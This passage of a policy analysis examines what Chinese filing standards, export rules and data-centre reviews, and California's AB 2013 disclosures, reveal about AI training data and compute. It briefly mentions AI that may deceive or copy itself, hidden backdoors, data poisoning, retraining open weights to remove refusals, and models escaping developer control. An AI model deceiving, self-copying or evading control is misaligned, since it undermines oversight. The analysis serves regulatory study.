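To pass the refusal tests, a chatbot must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that are extreme or try to draw out unlawful content, and no more than 15 of 300 ordinary questions. The ordinary questions have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. The chatbot therefore has to discuss these subjects in a way that satisfies the censors, rather than avoid politics altogether.

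### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The standard was developed from TC260-003, a technical document that the national committee for cybersecurity standards released in February 2024. A comparison with the translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) shows that the standard kept most of the numbers but dropped several clauses that matter for AI safety or computing.

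| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term risks | Pay close attention to them, and be cautious with AI that may deceive, copy or modify itself | No such clause |
| Malware, biological and chemical weapons | Focus on these as security risks | No such clause |
| Another company's base model | Use only a filed one | No such clause |
| Chips and computing power | Assess the security of supply | No such clause |
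| Copyright material in the corpus | Advice to publish a summary | No such clause |
| Assessment report | A result for every provision, with three responsible people signing | No set form |
| Corpus sample for people to check | 4,000 items in total | 4,000 items of each type |
| Corpus pass marks | In the main requirements | In an appendix "for reference" |
| Hidden backdoors in models | No such clause | Regular inspection |
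| Models that run on users' devices | No such clause | Rules on activation, safety logs and updates |

The newer text is stricter on some technical points. A company with text, images and video must now check three samples of 4,000 instead of one. But the corpus tests have moved into an appendix of reference methods, which gives a company more room to argue that another method is just as good. The 5% limit for sources and the 90% pass mark for answers remain in the main text.

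Dropping the three signatures looks like a step backwards. Under TC260-003, when a company assessed itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legality all had to sign the report, so an official who later found a false statement knew whom to hold responsible. The CAC may still ask for signatures when a company files, but the new standard no longer requires them.

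### Who sees the file

The provincial office and the CAC see the company's full submission, but the public sees little more than the name of the service, its provider and its filing number. Users can also look up information on the separate website for algorithm filings, as China Justice Observer notes. Its entries cover the algorithm and the service, but companies do not have to publish the self-assessment report.

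Users learn a little more from the service itself. The 2025 standard requires a chatbot to display its intended users and purposes, its limitations, the personal information it collects, and summary information about its models and algorithms. These disclosures need not include the size or contents of the training corpus. TC260-003 advised publishing a summary of copyright material, which would have given authors and publishers something to examine. American data disclosure rules come closer to that advice.

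The legal basis for this secrecy is Article 19 of the 2023 measures, which requires everyone who takes part in assessments and inspections to protect state secrets, trade secrets and personal information. Developers can therefore give the CAC more than they would publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials study a file closely or only check that it is complete.

China requires live applications to publicly display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use. With enough of these labels, an outsider could map which products depend on which models. If a widely used model turned out to be dangerous, officials could quickly find the applications that call it.

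### The number of filings and how China enforces them

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, the CAC added 133 filings, an increase of 12%, and local offices added 224 registrations, an increase of 31%. The new filings included three services that run on phones and one that interacts with users in a humanlike way.

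These figures show a working system with wide coverage. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026, according to a state research centre's report in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). But the system does not separate the few models that might pose extreme risks from the rest. Epoch AI counted only four Chinese models at or above 10^25 FLOP as of mid-2025. Even if that number has since grown tenfold, the great majority of filings are for much smaller models.

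The CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in the same two months. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates evidently do not change the public record. Under the 2025 standard, companies should repeat their safety assessment in-house after an important update, but they do not have to send the result to anyone. A service could therefore keep its number while post-training made the model behind it much more capable.

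Under the 2023 measures, officials first apply the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws are silent, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The 2022 algorithm rules also allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,400 to $14,000, for serious failures to file. If a company files false material, officials can cancel its filing. Losing access to the Chinese market would hurt a large developer far more than these trivial fines.

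App stores also put pressure on developers to comply, including small developers that regulators may never inspect. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple now collects compliance information for apps in mainland China that generate content or have features subject to a security assessment. Developers must provide this information when they submit a new app, and have until 31 January 2027 to provide it for existing apps. Those that use another company's technology may also have to show an agreement with that company.

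China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement has become stricter in 2026 and attributes this to sector-specific rules and rules on labelling AI-generated content. An official can spot a missing label by opening an app, but checking a false claim about a corpus requires access to the corpus and people who know how to examine it. CSET doubts how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

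### What the system does about catastrophic risk

The filing system mainly controls what chatbots tell the public. Some of its tests make a model's launch depend on its political answers, which critics of censorship will see as a harm in itself. Other parts, such as the rules on discrimination and personal information, have close equivalents in many countries. Very little of the standard deals with the large-scale accidents and attacks that SB 53 calls catastrophic risk.

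Some requirements improve safety slightly. For example, a model is safer if it reliably refuses to promote terrorism. The standard also requires companies to look for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs and separate the systems they use for training from those that serve customers. The companion standard recommends checks for poisoned data, which attackers plant to make a model fail or misbehave. Its source records could help more. An official who can search a corpus by dataset could find out whether a model was trained on collections of pathogen sequences, and test it accordingly.

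The question banks are less useful here because they test what a model will do, not what it can do. A model that can design a pathogen but refuses to do so passes the refusal test. If its weights are open, anyone with modest resources can retrain it until it stops refusing. Assessing the underlying danger therefore requires testing what the model can do when it isn't refusing. The standard has no such test for weapons or cyberattacks, or for whether a model can escape its developer's control.

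TC260-003 named several of these dangers in a clause on long-term risks. The clause had no test or pass mark, so removing it probably changed little in companies' daily work. But regulators could have built on it, for example by adding a section on biological weapons to the question bank. China now addresses such risks mainly in separate frameworks for frontier AI, which do not determine whether a service gets its filing number.

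The procedure still has strengths as a base for stronger rules. It makes developers of every size assess their services, and officials must make a decision about each one. Officials can also check some of the evidence without trusting the developer, by putting their own questions to a chatbot and comparing the results with the company's report. Nobody can do this with a published safety framework. If China decided to require tests for dangerous abilities, it would already have an office to receive the results and a penalty that companies fear. The exemption for internal use would be harder to remove, because that would mean extending the rules to cover development as well as services.

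### Whether a filing reveals training compute

Neither the 2023 measures nor the 2025 standard requires developers to report total compute, the number of chips or the length of a training run. The closest provision is the inspection power in Article 19 of the measures. In the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), officials can require a provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work. The translation that AGORA reproduces has "models" instead of "scale". The difference matters because the scale of the data is one of the two figures in the token formula for training compute. An explanation of the algorithm could provide the other, the number of weights used per token.

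The corpus check might also indirectly reveal the scale of training. If the Guangzhou company reports that its 10% sample contained a billion documents, an official can work out that the whole corpus holds about 10 billion. At an average of 1,000 tokens per document, that is 10 trillion tokens. If the model uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, one pass through the corpus takes about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is rough. It doubles if the documents are twice as long or if the company trains on everything twice, and it leaves out reinforcement learning. But the CAC could still use it to conclude that training this model took far less than 10^26 FLOP.

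Records of AI-generated data would help with a different part of the count, because a regulator could use them to see that a developer had trained its model on the output of a stronger one. SB 53's counting rule does not mention this practice. The companion standard also directs companies that fine-tune in several rounds to record and disclose when each earlier round took place and what it changed. This history of post-training is more detailed than any of the three American state laws requires, but it does not include how much computing each round used.

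Of these texts, only TC260-003 told companies to assess the supply chain for the chips, software, tools and computing power they used, focusing on whether supply would continue. These assessments could have shown officials what kind of chips a developer depended on, but not how many it had or how long they ran. The 2025 standard omits this clause.

The CAC may know more than these texts suggest, because it writes its own application forms and can question a company while reviewing its filing. It could obtain a compute figure for every newly filed model by adding one line to a form. But it would receive the figure only at launch, and would receive none for models kept inside the company.

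## What else the Chinese state learns about training

The CAC learns about a model through filing only when a developer launches a public service in mainland China. Other parts of the Chinese state deal with AI through safety guidance, export rules and the approval of data centres. Of these, only the export rules require developers to report a model because of its size or ability, and they have done so since October 2026.

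| Channel | Binding? | What it reveals about training | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Nothing | Nobody |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | Yes, but it sets tasks for the state | Nothing | Nobody |
| Companies' safety commitments | No | Whatever a company chooses to publish | The public |
| Export registration | Yes, since 16 October 2026 | That a company believes its technology is on the draft control list | Commerce ministry |
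| Energy review of new data centres | Yes | A site's location and expected electricity use | Planning authorities |
| Informal requests | Hard to refuse | Whatever officials think to ask | The agency that asks |

### Guidance on frontier risks

TC260, the committee behind the filing standards, also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. It released version 1.0 in September 2024, 2.0 a year later and 3.0 in September 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC uses the committee's technical strength and these yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy. The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, calls the first version non-binding.

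TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) contains an early hint of compute-based oversight. It recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, as well as systems used in particular industries. It gives no number for the threshold, and "computing capacity" could mean either the compute used in training or the hardware a system runs on. The filing procedure never included such a threshold.

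Version 2.0 makes technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life cycle, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards. The framework also adds principles for grading risk by where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. Compute could serve as a rough proxy for intelligence but has little to do with the other criteria. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the document as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, including the misuse of open-source models and loss of control. The 2025 filing standard left out similar dangers. But Version 2.0's recommendations are advice and do not oblige anyone to send training records to the government.

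Chinese guidance can become a national standard, as TC260-003 did, although that document lost its clauses on deception, self-copying and weapons in the process. More standards may follow. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which filing does not, but they would give officials new information only if companies had to submit the results.

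Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added its first mention of AI. The new article commits the state to support research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives later regulations a stronger legal basis but does not itself require developers to report anything about training.

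In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about their safety work. A company that drops these commitments risks only embarrassment, as was the case for the commitments American companies made before SB 53. The developers did not promise to give officials a compute total or notify them of training runs.

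### The export rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) published the proposal as *Announcement No. 48* and took comments until 15 November. The additions are still a draft, but the announcement immediately required companies to register on the ministry's online system before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement also covers exports already under way and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

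A company has to register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item account of the draft, points out that registration is not a licence. Once the catalogue is final, companies will need a licence to export restricted technologies and will not be allowed to export banned ones.

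The items that matter most for training are:

| Technology | Draft treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data", then offered as a service | Banned |
| Models trained on "important data", then offered as a service | Restricted |
| Models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or with at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below | Restricted |
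| Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Restricted |

The third item brings a compute threshold into Chinese rules, set at almost exactly the 10^26 operations used in California's SB 53. California's threshold determines which developers have safety duties at home, while the one in the Chinese draft determines which models are valuable or sensitive enough to control at the border.

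Because a model needs to meet only one of the three tests, most registrations may have nothing to do with compute. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as models with more than 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Its main training run used about a tenth of the operations needed to meet the compute test.

The test for weights is a poor measure of training compute, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its main training run takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, yet the model is on the list. An official who assumed that every listed model had passed the compute threshold would greatly overestimate the compute used to train many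 of them.

**Open-weight models.** The controls do not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. V4-Pro is therefore exempt despite its ranking, because DeepSeek has published its weights. New releases are not exempt, but the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that open-source exports would qualify for automatic licences, so a company could in most cases export as soon as it had reported. The same would apply to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad.

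Developers have already used the temporary system for open releases. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. DeepSeek has registered too, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster.

This partly fills a gap in the filing system, which appears not to cover developers that only publish weights. The ministry now learns of some of these models before anyone can download them, which is the last point at which a government could prevent the release. But an automatic licence leaves officials almost no time to examine a model, and registration alone doesn't give them any test results.

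### What the commerce ministry learns from a registration

The announcement lists the main information a company must supply: the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. The online form may require more.

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to license a model with 3 trillion weights to a cloud company in Malaysia for $20 million. The ministry learns about both companies, the planned use and the price, and can infer that the developer thinks its model is on the list. The listed information does not include how many tokens the developer trained the model on, which chips it used or when the training took place. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the ministry learns even less, because the recipient is anyone with an internet connection and the price may be zero.

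The items on data could reveal something more specific. "Core data" and "important data" are legal categories for information whose misuse could harm national security or the public interest, and core data is the more sensitive of the two. A developer that registers a model because it trained on important data tells the ministry that the corpus contains such data. 玉渊谭天 notes that this item applies whatever the model's size. To answer correctly, the developer has to know what is in its corpus, and the source records that China's data standards recommend would help.

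All of this depends on the developer, because exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is covered. The compute item, as Token Runner reproduces it, does not specify whether post-training counts, so a developer that reaches 10^26 FLOP only when reinforcement learning is included could decide either way. If it decided that its technology was not covered, the ministry would probably not notice, because it would have no compute figure to check.

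The larger gap is in what counts as an export. The spokesperson said the controls do not cover offering a restricted model to foreigners through an app, a website or an API (the interface that lets other software call a model). A developer could use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a closed model, sell access to it around the world and never register it. The register will therefore contain more information about models whose weights leave China than about those that developers keep to themselves. This is sensible for an export rule, because API customers do not receive the technology, but it makes the register a poor tool for finding the largest training runs.

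The cluster item is similarly limited because it covers exporting the technology for large clusters, such as the fast links between chips, but not building a cluster inside China. The ministry could still learn from registration about some clusters that Chinese companies build in other countries, which domestic planning offices would not see. Ten thousand chips that each peak at 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation, would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations. The technology for a cluster is therefore likely to be on the list well before the cluster is large enough to do that much training quickly.

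Full licensing may produce better information than registration. Under China's existing rules, an application to export restricted technology goes through a technical review as well as a trade review, and reviewers could ask how a developer had calculated its compute. Their best opportunity to ask would be in reviewing private licensing deals. Open releases, which include many of China's strongest models, would mostly receive automatic licences and so avoid the review.

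### Data centres and the national computing network

Chinese authorities know a good deal about where large computing sites are, because companies need permission to build them. An investment project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year generally needs an energy review before construction. About 400 modern chips running all year would use that much, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling. A site big enough to train a leading model would use many times more. Companies that rent out data-centre capacity also need a telecoms licence from the industry ministry.

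Beijing also steers where these sites are built. In 2022 it launched a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", choosing eight regional hubs and encouraging companies to build in western provinces with cheap power. It is also building a national computing network to let customers in one region use spare capacity in another. Under a 2025 plan, the industry ministry aims to connect public computing centres through common standards by 2028.

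Officials who know a site's location and power supply can estimate the most training that could happen there. A site with 10,000 chips and a 14-megawatt supply could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. But those operations could go to one large training run, fifty small ones, or a year of answering customers' questions. A developer could also spread a run over several sites, each of which looks too small for it. Energy reviews happen before construction, so they give officials a forecast of electricity use rather than a record of the computing done at the site.

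The company that operates the cluster has the missing records, because its scheduling software logs which team or customer used which chips and for how long. State-owned telecoms companies operate many of China's data centres, so the state could get these logs from businesses it controls. The national network could create more logs, because a platform that sends jobs to spare chips has to record where each job went. Neither source is as useful for the private clusters of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which use much of their capacity themselves and have little reason to offer it to a shared network.

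Even basic figures on data centre use have been patchy. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the NDRC had begun a nationwide assessment of data centres after a building boom left much of the new capacity idle. The agency would have had less need for this assessment if operators had been sending it reliable, regular reports on how busy their chips were.

### What officials can obtain informally

Many observers assume that none of these gaps matters because Chinese officials can ask companies for the information, and there is much to support this view. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company that depends on the government for filings, building permits and export licences has good reason to help.

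Officials talk to developers long before they publish a rule. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the commerce ministry has led closed-door meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June 2026, with the NDRC also involved. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, the talks covered unreleased models. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft list told 玉渊谭天 that its technical limits kept changing as the industry advanced. Officials could hardly have set limits such as 2 trillion weights without some idea of what companies were building.

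This shows that officials have access to developers, but they may not have seen training records, since discussing whether to restrict an unreleased model doesn't require going through its compute logs.

The case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that made a popular AI agent, shows the strength and limits of informal power. As 荣 recounts, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several ministries began an investigation within two weeks. The NDRC's investment review office banned the deal in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that it was over. The government stopped the sale, but it acted publicly only after the technology and core staff had left China. Officials may have known earlier and chosen to wait. However, 荣 credits the case with pushing China towards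 formal export rules, which suggests that the government found its existing methods inadequate. The ministry's explanation also suggests this, since one stated purpose of registration is to find out what technology companies want to export.

Responsibility is also split among several agencies. The CAC holds the filings, the commerce ministry holds the export register, planning authorities review data centres, and the industry ministry licenses their operators. Geopolitechs expects the CAC to concentrate on domestic rules while a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, represents China abroad. The Communist Party's leadership could order these agencies to pool their information, and in an emergency it surely would. Routine sharing would be harder, because each agency collects information for its own purpose and in its own format.

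The number of people in these agencies who could interpret a training log is not public. The state appears to rely heavily on companies for expertise. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that leading firms helped draft version 2.0 of the safety framework. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) warns that safety testing is becoming harder and that traditional management methods fit AI poorly. The academy is a state research institute, so it has no obvious motive to understate the government's abilities.

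Beijing can therefore probably get an answer to almost any specific question it asks a company. It is much less likely to have a continuous record of who is training what. To check whether a developer was secretly training a model above 10^26 FLOP, an official would first need a reason to suspect that developer, then logs from the cluster's operator and an engineer who could tell a training run from ordinary customer traffic.

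## What developers publish about data and compute

Chinese filings and export registrations go to officials, as do the summaries of internal risk that California collects. People outside government have to rely on what developers publish, some of it because California requires it and some by choice. They can use these documents to calculate the training compute of several open-weight models quite closely, but for most of the leading closed models they can only estimate it from indirect evidence.

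### What California's AB 2013 requires

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their own websites. The duty covers any system or service that Californians can use, free or paid, if it first came out or changed substantially on or after 1 January 2022. According to the current text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), the developer must give a high-level summary that includes:

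1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers, with estimates for datasets that keep changing;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
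7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

California's AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft in national airspace, and defence systems available only to a federal body. It has no threshold for compute or revenue, so it covers a small company's image generator as well as the largest chatbots. The definitions in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) count fine-tuning, testing and validation as training. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it to the public must therefore post a summary, though apparently only of the data it used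 itself. Companies do not have to post a summary for models that only their own staff use.

None of the twelve items concerns compute. The closest is the number of data points, because the token formula for training compute uses the number of training tokens. But the law does not define "data point", so a developer with 10 billion documents averaging 1,000 tokens each could report either 10 billion data points or 10 trillion. Even an exact count of the tokens in the datasets would not show how many times the developer trained on them.

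If a developer gave the dates of first use separately for each model, they would show roughly when work on that model began, which SB 53 does not require anyone to reveal.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, the law also has no compliance mechanism, does not define "high-level" and has no protections for trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce AB 2013 through California's Unfair Competition Law. The state's justice department has asked for money from that law's fund to enforce AB 2013. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on whether a court counted a missing summary as one violation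 or many.

### How specific the summaries are

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. Anthropic's document is longer and more structured. xAI also posted a brief California summary, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which it wrote to meet a separate EU requirement, is more informative.

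| | OpenAI, for California | Anthropic, for California | xAI, for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All systems together | Claude models together | Grok 4.5 only |
| Dataset size | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion text tokens, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Refers readers to the card for each model | Web crawling from January 2024 to June 2026 |
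| First use of the data | 2021 | No date | Not on the form |
| Copyright material | May be present | May be present | Has licensed some text and images |

OpenAI's figure for size is almost useless for estimating compute, because "trillions" could mean 2 trillion tokens or 900 trillion. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, the main training run would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP at the low end and 5.4 × 10^26 at the high end, so the model could be far below California's 10^26 threshold or well above it. The date of first use is also odd, because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The date presumably refers only to datasets behind the systems the law covers.

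Anthropic's figure of "billions" looks too low. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, estimates that it is too low by four to six orders of magnitude and notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The gap is that wide only if "billions" means a few billion. But even 999 billion tokens would be about a fifteenth of Llama 3's total, and it is hard to believe a leading developer used so little in 2026.

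Johnston finds other gaps in Anthropic's summary. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for the collection period, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 does not give one. Anthropic also says its datasets may include aggregate consumer information if the sources did, which is true of any dataset. Court cases had already shown that Anthropic downloaded pirated books, and Johnston reports that it had also bought printed books to scan them. The summary does not specifically mention either, so the public has learned more about these sources from litigation than from the disclosure law. Johnston still rates Anthropic's summary as perhaps the best among its peers.

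A developer can be open about a model's size but say little about its training data. According to Willison (2026), the American company Thinking Machines released the weights of its Inkling model and stated that it had trained the model on 45 trillion tokens, but its training data documentation contains "almost nothing of interest".

Some of this vagueness is probably lawful, since the statute requires only a high-level summary and permits ranges. But "may include" is a poor answer when the question is whether something is present, and a range that is too low should not count as one. Many developers were waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would post, and Goodwin (2026) expects them to base their own summaries on these. Unless the state objects, the typical summary will probably continue to have this little detail.

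The law also omits much of what a safety researcher would want to know. Johnston criticises it for requiring dates of first use but not requiring developers to say whether the data includes information about biological weapons or questions from the tests they use to evaluate models. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with such weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether developers have removed it. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose that it cleaned its data and why, but does not clearly require it to list what it removed, so the law only partly addresses this concern.

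### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted its limited California summary the next day. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked a federal court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued. It makes three constitutional arguments:

- The sources, size and cleaning of its datasets are trade secrets, and forcing the company to publish them takes its property without compensation.
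- The law compels speech, which the First Amendment normally forbids. xAI says consumers care how a model performs and that only competitors would use the details.
- The law is too vague, because developers cannot tell which datasets it covers or how much detail is enough.

California replied that the law requires companies to disclose only factual, commercial information and no trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). American courts usually give governments more freedom to require facts about a product than to compel other speech.

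Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's argument too general, because it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people choose between products, so he applied a moderately strict test to the speech claim. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning that claim, but an injunction requires more. The vagueness claim failed at this stage partly because xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

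xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend enforcement, and the lower court has paused the rest of the case. In the meantime xAI must comply.

xAI's EU document weakens its claim about secrecy. A company that can tell the European public its text data exceeds 10 trillion tokens, and that it crawled the web from January 2024 to June 2026, will struggle to show that similar statements in California would ruin it. Its complaint about vagueness is better. The EU form has boxes to tick, while California's list begins with "including, but not limited to", so a developer cannot be sure when it has disclosed enough. One of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information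 ends.

In defending AB 2013, California told the courts that the law requires only high-level descriptions, so it would be awkward for the state to demand exact token counts later. If the state wins, the law could survive without making the summaries much more informative.

Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that a win for xAI on speech would also provide a way to attack SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. They lead the legal work of a non-profit that filed a brief for the state, so they have reason to stress the stakes, but their concern is sound for published documents. SB 53 does have some protection because it lets developers redact trade secrets, which LawAI, a legal research institute, describes as a safety valve. The concern applies less to confidential reports, because Judge Bernal distinguished a duty to inform the public from a duty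 to report to the government, and because a confidential report does less damage to a trade secret. Requiring developers to report training compute privately to a regulator would therefore probably be easier to defend than AB 2013.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what developers disclose, without limiting itself to what any one law requires. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check whether each company discloses 100 items of information about how it builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company earns one point for each item it discloses adequately. Some companies prepare a report for the researchers, who search public documents for information about the others.

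In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release.

The fall in the average score overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. The researchers made their list of items tougher, adding some on how companies acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These revisions would have changed the average even if no company had changed what it published. The low scores on data and compute are more reliable evidence because most of the companies share them within the same edition.

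DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Meta all scored below the average, so the index does not support a simple contrast between open Chinese developers and closed American ones. The total score can also hide the information that matters most for compute-based oversight. DeepSeek publishes enough about its models for anyone to calculate the size of their main training runs, but it loses points for saying little about its data and users. A company could gain many points by documenting its usage policies and complaints procedure without disclosing any figures about training. An official looking for large runs should use the separate items on compute instead of the total.

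### Who publishes the figures behind compute

American laboratories used to publish these figures routinely. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights, the number of tokens and the total compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety, and most leading American developers of closed models have since done the same.

Developers that release weights are in a different position. Anyone who downloads a model can count its weights and see how many it uses per token, so there is little point in keeping those figures secret. The number of tokens is then the only other figure needed to estimate the main run:

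| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Weights per token | Training tokens | Main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | United States | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling (2026) | United States | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro (2026) | China | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Reflection's Beam (2026) | United States | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

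The figure for Inkling is approximate because its 45 trillion tokens include images, audio and video, which may need a different amount of computing per token than text. Still, an outsider can use one line of arithmetic to place this American model slightly above the EU's threshold of 10^25, while nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for its latest model.

Chinese developers came to seem more open mainly because many of their strongest models had open weights. They also had commercial reasons to publish. A small company can win the trust of foreign customers with a detailed technical report, and the low number of chip hours DeepSeek reported for V3 was good advertising. American companies that sell access to closed models gain less from publishing such detail, because customers can judge the product directly and competitors could use the figures to estimate the product's cost.

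By late 2026, the division is therefore better described as one between open and closed models than between China and the United States. The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, launched Qwen3-Max in September 2025 without releasing the weights. It stated that the model had more than a trillion weights and had trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many weights it used per token. The main run would have taken 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 20 billion weights per token and 2.2 × 10^25 at 100 billion, so an outsider cannot tell from these figures whether the model passed 10^25 FLOP.

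Developers publish chip hours less often than weights and token counts, and many omit them even when they release the weights. DeepSeek gave them for V3, and Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which implies a plausible utilisation of about 35%. Chinese companies have an additional reason to withhold this information, because American export controls restrict the chips they can buy, and a company that named a restricted chip would face questions about how it got it.

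Published figures also tend to cover only the main training run, though Reflection's account of Beam's reinforcement learning is a partial exception. As post-training grows, a developer can publish everything about its main run and still leave out a larger share of its total compute each year.

### Estimating compute when developers are silent

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of closed models from indirect evidence, such as what executives have said about a run, the size of the developer's cluster, or the model's test scores. Each method requires an assumption that the developer could easily confirm or correct.

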